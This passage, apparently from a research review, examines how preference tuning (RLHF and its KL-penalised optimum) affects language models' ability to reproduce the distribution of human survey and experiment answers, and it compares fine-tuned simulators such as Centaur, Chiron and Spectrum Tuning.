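| SIMBENCH, people are divided | No | Stated percentages | Base |

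Results from the one-shot games give the textbook rule some support. Tuned models did better on all 12 types, but by the smallest margins on chicken, hero and leader. These are the games with two equilibria that favour different players, and theory gives no way to choose between them. The rule also fits the large losses that Binz and colleagues found on reasoning tasks, since people often use shortcuts, while reasoning models learn to give the correct answer.

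Neither rule explains why losses are also especially large in psycholinguistics. One task in this domain is deciding whether a string of letters is an English word. There is usually a correct answer, and people presumably agree on it in most cases, so tuned models ought to do well. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are good at such tasks because they are primarily models of language.

When the tuned model states percentages, the level of agreement among people is a reasonable guide to whether it or its base version will do better on a single survey question. Researchers can expect a large tuned model to beat its base version when they simulate a near-consensus, but not when they study a divisive issue. This guide hasn't been shown to work for games or whole experimental sessions, where it seems to matter more whether the prompt already contains some of the person's choices. That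 would explain why tuned models won on lotteries that people saw one at a time, while base models did better on the risky choices in Psych-201, where the model could read all of a participant's earlier choices. The two tests also used different measures, so this explanation isn't certain. Researchers could test it directly by scoring matched base and tuned models on only the first response of each session in Psych-201, which is public.

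## Why preference tuning can move answers away from human ones

The mathematics of RLHF predicts part of the mixed pattern in these comparisons, in which tuning helps on some tests and hurts on others. RLHF trains a model to give answers with a high reward, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the goal of this training as

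J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀(x) is the probability of answer x in the starting model, π(x) is its probability in the model being trained, and r(x) is its reward. E[r(x)] is the average reward of the model's answers. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / π₀(x)],

which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much moving apart costs.

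Without the penalty, the model would lose all its variety. If answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0.5, every B lowers the average reward, so the best strategy is always to answer A. This is true even if B's reward is only slightly lower. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

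With the penalty, the best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z, and put the result into J. The terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The first term is fixed and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*.

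The training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. For any two answers the rescaling cancels out:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation on the same solution, so in theory the argument covers that method too.

### How the same training can hurt and help

If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's and β is 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4. The table applies this to two survey questions and scores the answers with the single-question formula from Hu and colleagues, in which a score of 0 is as good as a uniform guess.

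| Question | People | Starting model | Tuned model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 92 / 8 | 100 | −217 |
| Near-consensus | 95 / 5 | 70 / 30 | 94.5 / 5.5 | 44 | 99 |

On the divisive question, the odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, which gives A a share of 11.1/12.1, or 92%. That is 32 points too high, while a uniform guess would be only 10 points off. On the other question, the odds rise from 2.3 to 17.2, and A's share ends up almost exactly where people put it. The same training ruins one prediction and repairs the other, much as tuning did in SIMBENCH. (The benchmark divides by an average over the dataset instead. With an average of 0.335, the scores would go from 100 to 5 and from 25 to 99.)

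Tuning helps here only because the starting model's prediction was too even and the reward was higher for the majority's answer. If the starting model had already matched the 95/5 split, tuning would have moved it to 99/1 and lowered its score by about 10 points. If the reward had been higher for B by the same amount, tuning would have moved the 70/30 prediction to 24/76, for a score of −58.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking training

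Hu and colleagues explain the loss of variety by the direction in which each kind of training measures divergence. Let p be the target distribution and q the model's. The forward divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

and the reverse divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q ln(q/p).

The forward version weights each error by the target's probabilities, so it is large if the model almost never gives an answer that is common in the target. The reverse version weights errors by the model's own probabilities, so it increases only a little when the model leaves out a common answer, but a lot when the model often gives a rare one. Researchers call the forward version *mass-covering* and the reverse version *mode-seeking* (a mode is a peak of the distribution). Pretraining minimises the forward divergence from the training text, while the identity above shows that RLHF minimises the reverse divergence from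 π*.

An invented question that splits people into two camps shows the difference. Lower figures are better.

| Strongly disagree / neutral / strongly agree | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Target: 49 / 2 / 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that covers both camps: 30 / 40 / 30 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Model that picks one camp: 96 / 2 / 2 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

If only the last two models were available, forward training would yield the one that covers both camps, even though it adds a large neutral group that isn't in the population. Reverse training would yield the one that leaves out half the population. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes the same contrast when the model has one peak and the target has several.

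However, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this intuition doesn't necessarily carry over to RLHF. The direction of the divergence matters when the model can't match its target. A language model can put any probabilities on three answer letters, so it can match its target, and both divergences are then zero. In the 92/8 example, the model matches π* perfectly, but π* itself is far too one-sided. The reward gap and β cause that narrowing, and measuring the divergence the other way would not by itself prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues also found that the target of training with a forward penalty can be just as concentrated.

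### How much variety the penalty preserves

Korbak and colleagues say the penalty is why RLHF keeps much of the starting model's variety, while GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that, even with the penalty, the objective leads to little variety by construction under common settings. Both use the same formula, and their conclusions differ mostly because of β. With a reward gap of 0.5, a β of 1 would turn the 60/40 split into 71/29, and a β of 0.1 would turn it into 99.6/0.4. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low setting. At that value, a reward gap of just 0.005 would multiply the odds by 148.

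*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every answer that was possible in the starting model keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That limited sense of preventing collapse is of little use to a survey researcher, because an answer can remain possible and still almost never appear. With a β of 0.05, the share choosing B would fall from 40% to about 3 in 100,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better description, in which maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only counteracts it.

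The formula also predicts that if two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay as they were in the starting model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a flaw, because a good but unusual solution to a problem stays unusual. It would help in simulated surveys, because if raters had no preference between two opinions, a base model that reproduced the human split would still reproduce it after tuning. Explaining a loss of realism therefore requires identifying where the differences in reward come from.

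### From raters' preferences to reward gaps

Reward models usually assume that the share of raters who prefer A to B depends on the reward gap:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62% of raters preferring A. If the starting model is evenly split, tuning with a β of 1 reproduces the raters' 62/38 split, but a β of 0.25 produces an 88/12 split. So a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Raters do often disagree. Korbak and colleagues report that the contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72% of the time.

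One source of reward gaps is that people like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They suppose that the reward is the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

r(x) = r_true(x) + α ln π₀(x).

Putting this into the solution for π* gives

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^γ · e^(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

(The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling".) If α is positive, γ is above 1, so tuning exaggerates whatever the base model already favoured, even among answers of equal quality. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Replies more likely under a base model got higher ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

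With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.25, γ would be about 3.3, and a 60/40 split between equally good answers would become 79/21. But this probably overstates the effect on ordinary replies, because the estimate uses the likelihood per token while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole reply. For a reply of 200 tokens, the same bonus gives a γ of only about 1.01. The two likelihoods are the same for a single-letter answer, but raters seldom compare such answers. The study is good evidence that raters like familiar wording, but much weaker evidence that this preference narrows survey answers.

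Typicality bias also can't be the whole explanation. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, but Binz and colleagues found that tuning had changed which answers were most likely.

Rewarding conduct that raters approve of could produce such a change. If raters preferred the answer that only 40% of people give, again by a gap of 0.5, a 60/40 split would become 17/83. Shapira and colleagues favour this explanation for the base models' lead in repeated games, though tuned models might instead make less use of the earlier moves. None of these studies measured how raters would have scored the moves, which would test the explanation directly.

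### Personas and unpleasant traits

A persona prompt may only partly replace the helpful assistant with the person it describes. Suppose that person would choose B over A 80% of the time, and the base model predicts this correctly. If tuning has multiplied the odds of A, the assistant's usual answer, by 7.4 for every prompt, the tuned model will choose A 65% of the time, even though the person would choose it only 20% of the time.

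The evidence on whether the assistant's polite manner causes the gap is indirect. In bargaining and negotiation, Shapira and colleagues' base models won 101 comparisons to 5 against tuned models with the standard prompt, and 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player. If politeness caused the gap and a persona could switch it off, the selfish persona should have narrowed the gap. Either the persona didn't switch off the politeness or the gap has another cause. Peng's and Park's teams disagreed on whether a digital twin, a model given one person's data, answers more like that person or like the same model without the data. Neither study included a base model, so they can't show what tuning contributed.

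Training a model to avoid harmful output could have a stronger effect on unpleasant traits. If 30% of people admit to manipulating others and the reward for admitting it is 1 lower than for denying it, tuning with a β of 0.25 reduces the share to 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the very poor scores on Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs to this kind of training. Their breakdown by questionnaire covers only the five best models, all tuned. Base models might do just as badly, so testing this explanation requires comparing matched base and tuned models on those questionnaires.

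Safety training need not narrow answers on other subjects. Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative to an ordinary reward that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero and keeps all others in their original proportions. If insults were forbidden, a model trained this way would never produce one, but it would still choose between two harmless opinions in the same ratio as before.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

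Simulated choices can also be more rational than people's real ones. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems from a large experiment. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The rational benchmark is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

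People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this benchmark. The table shows the models' results when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step first.

| Model | Correlation with expected value, direct | With reasoning | Correlation with people, direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
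| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

With reasoning, all four models expected people to follow expected value more closely than people actually do. Claude 3 Opus, which the team tested only with reasoning, did the same. When the models answered directly, their predictions were less rational than people's choices. Reasoning still improved the correlation with people's choices, since the better gamble is often the popular one. For three of the four models in the table, it also increased the average squared error, partly because the reasoned answers hardly varied, so the predicted share of people choosing a gamble was close to 0% or 100%. Oddly, GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the prompt asked about monkeys.

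In a different task, the models inferred what someone liked from what that person had chosen. With reasoning, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people drew from the same choices. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, so the models had apparently reproduced how people think about one another instead of how they behave. Preference tuning could contribute to this, because raters who share the assumption might reward descriptions of people as more sensible than they are.

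The study doesn't test that idea, because all its models were tuned. Pretraining is another possible source. Liu, Geng and colleagues mention that editors remove mistakes and fallacies from much of the text that models learn from. Shapira and colleagues did compare base and tuned models on choices between lotteries, and the tuned ones predicted people better. So even if tuning makes a model's predictions more rational, it doesn't always make them less accurate.

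These models are all out of date. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases in economic and financial decisions. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but frequently gave the rational response in tasks about beliefs.

### How much variety tuning removes

Researchers had measured a loss of variety before most of this theory appeared. Kirk and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that RLHF significantly reduces the diversity of a model's output. Later models show the same tendency. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity by asking the tuned model for several replies and the probability of each, so a good part of that diversity was missing from the tuned model's ordinary answers.

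Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran the most direct test on choices between fixed options in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Their prompt specified a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one answer drawn from it. They repeated each request 200 times and compared the answers with the target. GPT-4o answered A every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies, and when 42 was ruled out, it gave 37 in 52%.

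They then compared matched pairs on five such targets. The figures are average total variation distances, so 0 would be perfect.

| Model | Training after the base stage | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Includes RLHF | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction tuning, no RLHF | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Several stages, including direct preference optimisation | 0.20 | 0.54 |

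Tuning made every family worse on average, although the tuned Llama was much better than its base version at the 70/30 target. The base models were also unreliable, and each failed two of the five tests. Extra training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with a lot of extra pretraining, mainly for programming, scored 0.17.

If Mistral wasn't trained with RLHF, RLHF can't explain its result. In OLMo 2, about two fifths of the increase in distance from human answers came before any preference tuning, although the stages build on one another. The distance grew from 0.236 to 0.321 with instruction tuning, then to 0.411 with direct preference optimisation and 0.442 with the final reinforcement learning.

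Instruction tuning trains a model on example answers rather than maximising a reward. Korbak and colleagues note that this kind of training minimises a forward divergence from the examples, so the model should copy whatever variety they contain. They contain little if every prompt comes with a single polished answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples with a realistic spread could bring models closer to the target, whether they started out too varied or too uniform. By contrast, preference optimisation reduced variety in the earlier work that the paper reviews.

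### Is the human distribution hidden or lost?

Jang and colleagues believe that tuning damages a model's ability to produce varied answers but not its information about how people's answers are distributed. In their test on 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o answered as 100 different personas, and the combined answers were 0.46 away from the real ones. When the prompt asked for the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. Using personas copied from people who had answered each question didn't help, as the distance was 0.48. In a smaller check, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. A real person may well be that consistent, but each persona listed only six characteristics and so represented many people who would disagree with each other.

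Asking for percentages worked better than using personas even on the 25 questions where asking for percentages did worst (0.34 against 0.49). So the model's lack of information about some questions doesn't fully explain the personas' poor results.

The artificial targets support this view less than they seem to. GPT-4o described them almost perfectly, with an average distance of 0.03, but it only had to repeat percentages given in the prompt. The Pew result is more informative, but it can't show that nothing was lost in tuning. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model for comparison, and the percentages GPT-4o gave may come from published polls in its training data rather than from whatever would have produced its answers as a respondent.

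The formula supports the "hidden" view, at least for ideal training. Since no probability falls to zero, anyone who knew the rewards and the exact tuned probabilities could divide out the factor e^(r/β) and recover the starting distribution. In practice, nobody knows the rewards for survey answers, and a probability of 3 in 100,000 is hard to estimate by sampling. Real training also changes the model's internal workings in ways the formula doesn't describe.

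Jang and colleagues also added the weight changes from tuning to the base model in increments. The distance from the targets rose with the size of the change. In OLMo 2, it went from 0.236 in the base model to 0.317 with the full change from instruction tuning, and to 0.410 when they increased that change by a further quarter. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the weight changes caused the increase. The experiment doesn't show whether the information survives in the tuned model, because setting the change to zero restores the base model.

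A better experiment would give the base and the tuned model an equal chance to state what they have learned:

1. Start from one base model and make two copies, one of which goes through the full preference tuning.
2. Train both copies briefly to write percentages, using only dice, coins and other examples that contain no opinions.
3. Ask both for response distributions on new survey questions whose results nobody has published.

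The two copies should do equally well on the new questions if tuning only hides the distribution, but the preference-tuned copy should do worse if tuning has erased or distorted part of it. Using unpublished results would prevent either copy from repeating memorised poll results, and the brief training would remove the tuned model's usual advantage in writing sensible percentages.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

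The theory could explain only part of the greater sensitivity to typos that Tjuatja and colleagues found in Llama 2's chat models. When a base model is almost evenly split, sharpening makes small shifts larger. If a typo moves its answers from 52/48 to 48/52 and tuning raises the probabilities to the power of 3, the tuned answers go from 56/44 to 44/56, a shift of 12 points instead of 4. But sharpening should also enlarge the shifts caused by meaningful changes of wording, and the chat models mostly responded less to those changes.

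The formula also does not explain why the order of the options matters so much. Jang and colleagues found that shuffling the options, rephrasing the question and moving the persona within the prompt made GPT-4o's answers to the same question far more varied. Changes to spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect. They did not test typos or explain why reordering the options can change the answer of a model that otherwise repeats itself. A new order could matter in the formula only by changing the starting probabilities or the rewards, and nothing in the formula implies that it should change either.

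Finally, π* is the best possible result of the training, and real training may stop well short of it or overshoot in places. Korbak and colleagues mention that in experiments with RLHF, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and their account doesn't yet explain this pattern. A researcher can therefore use the formula to work out which way a given reward should push the answers, but to predict how far a particular model has moved, they would need to know its rewards, its β and the course of its training, which companies seldom publish.

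## Methods meant to make answers more human-like

Researchers can't remove preference tuning from a finished commercial model, but they can train an open model further on what people actually answered, or question a finished model differently. Training on human answers uses the same kind of loss as instruction tuning, except that the examples disagree with one another. Suppose that 60% of the people in the training data answer A to a question and 40% answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

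loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest (0.67) when q is 0.6. A model that splits 92/8, like the tuned model in the earlier example, has a loss of 1.06. The training therefore pushes the model towards the human split, not towards the most popular answer.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known model of this kind, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains transcripts of 60,092 people making 10.7 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, and the training adjusted added parameters equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones.

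The table shows the average loss on choices that Centaur had not seen in training. Lower is better.

| Held-out test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

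A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. The second test used a task that Centaur had been trained on, but replaced its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

All four results test how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice when that person's earlier choices are in the prompt. A silicon sample has to generate the whole sequence of choices itself, so the team also ran three experiments in which Centaur continued from its own earlier choices. In the horizon task, where players choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In another task, its runs showed the same mixture of learning strategies as the human sample.

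In their later Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on further tasks outside its training data. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), whereas ordinary instruction tuning made models' predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations. So training after the base stage doesn't have to make a model less human-like.

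That gain did not extend to surveys. On SIMBENCH, Hu and colleagues scored Centaur at 8.54 and the ordinary tuned version of the same Llama model at 16.56. The tuned model had the advantage of stating percentages, which Centaur was not trained to do. The tasks also differed, since Centaur learned to predict a person's choices from that person's earlier ones, whereas most of SIMBENCH involves predicting how a population divides on a single question.

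### Does Centaur use the task or just the pattern of answers?

People's choices are partly predictable from their earlier choices alone. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how far Centaur relied on such patterns, using the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction to always output J, or removed everything except the list of choices.

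Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks with no instructions, and even with the false instruction. Given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand the instructions.

However, Centaur predicted significantly worse in every altered condition, so it had been using some of the missing information. When only the instructions are missing, the description of each trial still reveals much of the task. The false instruction is also a weaker test than it looks, because the transcript shows the participant repeatedly pressing other keys. A good predictor should ignore the instruction, as the participant evidently did.

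Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of the test. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and altered the prompts of 27 experiments. They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each change:

R = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from pure guessing. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing.

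R was still 0.84 without the instructions, so they mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found. But when the researchers also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the choices, it was −0.26. On average, then, these models depended on the content of the experiment. The negative values mean that the models were confidently wrong on prompts unlike any in their training, so these results don't show how well a model trained only on sequences of choices would have done. The test also used smaller models, not Centaur itself.

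The same study found that transfer to new experiments depends heavily on model size. Within the experiments in Psych-101, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 trained models beat the best model without this training, which had 14 billion parameters.

For simulation, the more serious criticism is about how Centaur behaves when it acts alone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used a task in which the better of two options becomes the worse one partway through. In some runs, Centaur never adjusted. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted choices less accurately but behaved more like the simple mathematical model that had produced the data. The study reports a similar pattern in the horizon task, on which the Centaur team had found human-like play. In a card-sorting test outside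 its training data, Centaur kept to outdated rules more often than people do, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better.

A likely reason is that Centaur's input during training always contained a real person's earlier choices. In a simulation, the input contains Centaur's own choices instead, so an early mistake becomes part of the basis for the next choice. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

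*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that a model trained on as much data as Centaur should be expected to learn the data's statistical regularities, and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. This objection matters if Centaur is meant as a theory of the mind, but researchers who only want realistic answers don't need an explanation.

### Training on survey results

Suh and colleagues trained four base models to predict how groups, such as people living in the American South, answer opinion polls. The training target was each group's whole response distribution, and the loss was the forward divergence from it. The training data covered 3,229 Pew Research Center questions and 22 groups. The researchers tested the models on Pew surveys about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

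The figures are Wasserstein distances from the human answers, averaged over questions and groups. "Prompt" is the best result from prompting without training.

| Model | Pew, prompt | Pew, trained | General Social Survey, prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
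| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Fresh sample of people | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the distance by 32% to 42%, although the paper gives a maximum of 46%. It also helped with groups missing from the training data. For the smallest model, training closed 47% of the gap between prompting and a fresh human sample for groups in the training data, and 43% for a set of groups that were not.

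The trained models' answers also depended on which group the prompt named. Among people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The smallest model's answers did not show this pattern before training but showed a similar one afterwards, although its training data included only two of the six educational levels.

These models are old, and even the best was about three times as far from the public as a fresh sample of people. More data would help only slowly, as Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much to reach 0.07. They did not test groups that combine several attributes, such as Black Republicans, for whom Kennedy and colleagues found simulated polls especially inaccurate.

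### Training on experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, did the same for experiments. Their dataset, SOCSCI210, contains 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments on nationally representative samples. The models learned to predict each person's answer from their demographics, the experimental condition and the question. The researchers trained the models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

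| Model | Accuracy for individuals | Distance from human distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary tuned version | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| The same, trained on people's answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| The same, trained on pairs of answers | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Uniform guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Human answers, resampled | – | 0.125 |

Accuracy is again measured by the average distance from people's answers, not the share of exact matches. Before the extra training, Qwen's distributions were no better than a uniform guess. Training on people's answers closed about two thirds of the gap between Qwen and resampled human data but made predictions for individuals less accurate, the same trade-off as with digital twins.

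The method in the third row was direct preference optimisation. The preferred answer was the one the person had given, and the rejected answer came from someone with a different demographic profile. Accuracy for individuals rose slightly, and the distributions also improved, though by less than with ordinary training. So the algorithm doesn't necessarily make answers less human-like when it learns from people's own survey answers.

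A researcher who already has data from one study can also train a model on some of its conditions and predict the rest. In one test, this reduced the distance for Llama 3 8B by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, which was below the 0.090 for resampled human answers. This is weaker evidence that the model can predict treatment effects than it appears, because most treatments shift answers only a little, so a model could do well by repeating the distribution it learned from the other conditions. A fairer baseline would repeat that distribution without using a language model. When the researchers held out questions instead of conditions, the distance fell by 49%.

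### Chiron, a successor from late 2026

Many published experiments report only averages, standard deviations and effects, so there are no individual answers to train on. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) used simulated respondents instead. They took answers that various language models had given to an experiment, selected as many respondents as the human study had, and changed as few answers as possible to match the published statistics. They then trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which they called Chiron, on 63 such experiments, along with questionnaires and personal writing.

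They tested it on 15 other experiments against the same Qwen model without this training, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Measure | Chiron | The four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the standardised effect | 0.22 | 0.80–3.90 |
| Correlation with human effects | 0.87 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Correct direction of effect | 90.5% | 78.6–83.3% |
| Error in response distributions | 0.076 | 0.125–0.164 |
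| Significant human effects found | 20 | 29–31 |
| Null results reproduced | 14 | 2–5 |

The first row exaggerates Chiron's lead, because too little variation in a model's answers inflates its standardised effects. In one pair of conditions, the answers from GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek did not vary at all. A few conditions with almost no variation could dominate an average over 25 effects. The problem has less influence on the correlation and the direction of effects, and Chiron led on both.

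Chiron was no better than the others at predicting whether a result would be significant. It was right on 34 of 53 tests, and they were right on 31 to 36. Chiron missed more real effects, while the others showed effects that people had not. A researcher screening ideas for an expensive trial may well prefer missed effects to false ones.

Chiron correctly predicted 50% of individuals' withheld answers, averaged over 29 questionnaires and similar sources, compared with 38% to 42% for the others. Its lead was smaller on the four sources left out of this part of its training, where it scored 39% and the others scored 31% to 37%. Three of those four sources were not wholly new to Chiron, because they had supplied data for another part of its training, in which it learned to estimate personality scores.

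Another weakness of the constructed respondents is that published statistics determine the averages and spread of their answers, but not how one respondent's answers relate to each other. Those relationships still come from the language models that wrote the original answers. Data from real people who each completed several tasks would help. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model on such data to predict a participant's choices in one task from their choices in another.

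### Keeping the spread of answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) teach a model to match distributions in general rather than in one field. They gathered more than 90 tasks in which several answers are valid, including survey answers, ratings, poems and draws from random number generators. Each training text begins with a description of the task and continues with examples in random order, often several answers from the same person, and the loss is computed only on the answers.

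When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of answers. With each further example, it can infer more about the particular person or process and narrow its prediction. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability to use examples in-context steerability, and found that ordinary tuning damages it. Across 76 comparisons, tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 and more accurate in seven.

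They applied the method to base models from three families and tested them on tasks from other sources. On the multiple-choice tasks, their models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. The models' most likely answer was right about as often as before, with no clear change in ten comparisons, a gain in three and a drop in two.

The results for Gemma 3 12B on individuals' answers to the World Values Survey show what had gone wrong in ordinary tuning:

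| Version | Most likely answer correct | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 |

The ordinary tuned model predicted a person's answer correctly nearly as often as the Spectrum-tuned model, but when it was wrong, it had assigned almost no probability to the person's actual answer. Spectrum Tuning corrected this overconfidence but did not make the model much better at distinguishing one person from another. The resulting model is not a replacement for an assistant, because the training drops the chat format.

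Training on human behaviour can also weaken a model's other abilities, though the evidence is mixed. The Centaur team found stable results on standard benchmarks, while Oh and Gobet report a measurable loss in abilities far from the training data.

Mixing the weights of a base model and its tuned version is cheaper, since it needs no further training:

w = w(base) + α · (w(tuned) − w(base)).

The mixture is the base model when α is 0 and the tuned model when α is 1. In Jang and colleagues' test of such mixtures with OLMo 2, the base model matched the target distributions best. An intermediate value therefore makes sense only for researchers who also need the tuned model's ability to follow instructions, and they have to measure how much of that ability each mixture keeps. The target distributions were also artificial, and a mixture that preserves variety in its answers could still misrepresent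 people's opinions.

### Asking for several answers, or for words instead of numbers

Verbalised sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, doesn't require retraining the model. The prompt asks for several replies and the probability of each. A tuned model asked for one reaction to a new tax tends to give its most probable one, so asking for five makes it include others. Unlike a verbalised distribution, this method doesn't need a fixed list of options.

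A survey needs accurate probabilities as well as the diversity that the method recovered in creative writing. The researcher can draw simulated participants from the listed replies in proportion to the stated probabilities, but if the model estimates that 40% of people would welcome the tax when 20% would, the sample will have the same error.

Ratings pose a similar problem, because models asked for a number from 1 to 5 tend to give mostly the same one or two values. In a 2025 study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, the model instead answers as a consumer and writes a short reaction to a product. Software then compares the meaning of that text with a reference sentence for each rating, such as one stating that the person would definitely buy the product, and gives more probability to the ratings that match more closely. A lukewarm reaction is therefore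 spread over several ratings.

The study compared the results with 57 surveys on personal care products, with 9,300 human respondents, and reports 90% of human reliability. That figure is a ratio of two correlations:

90% = correlation of simulated with human averages / correlation of one human sample's averages with another's.

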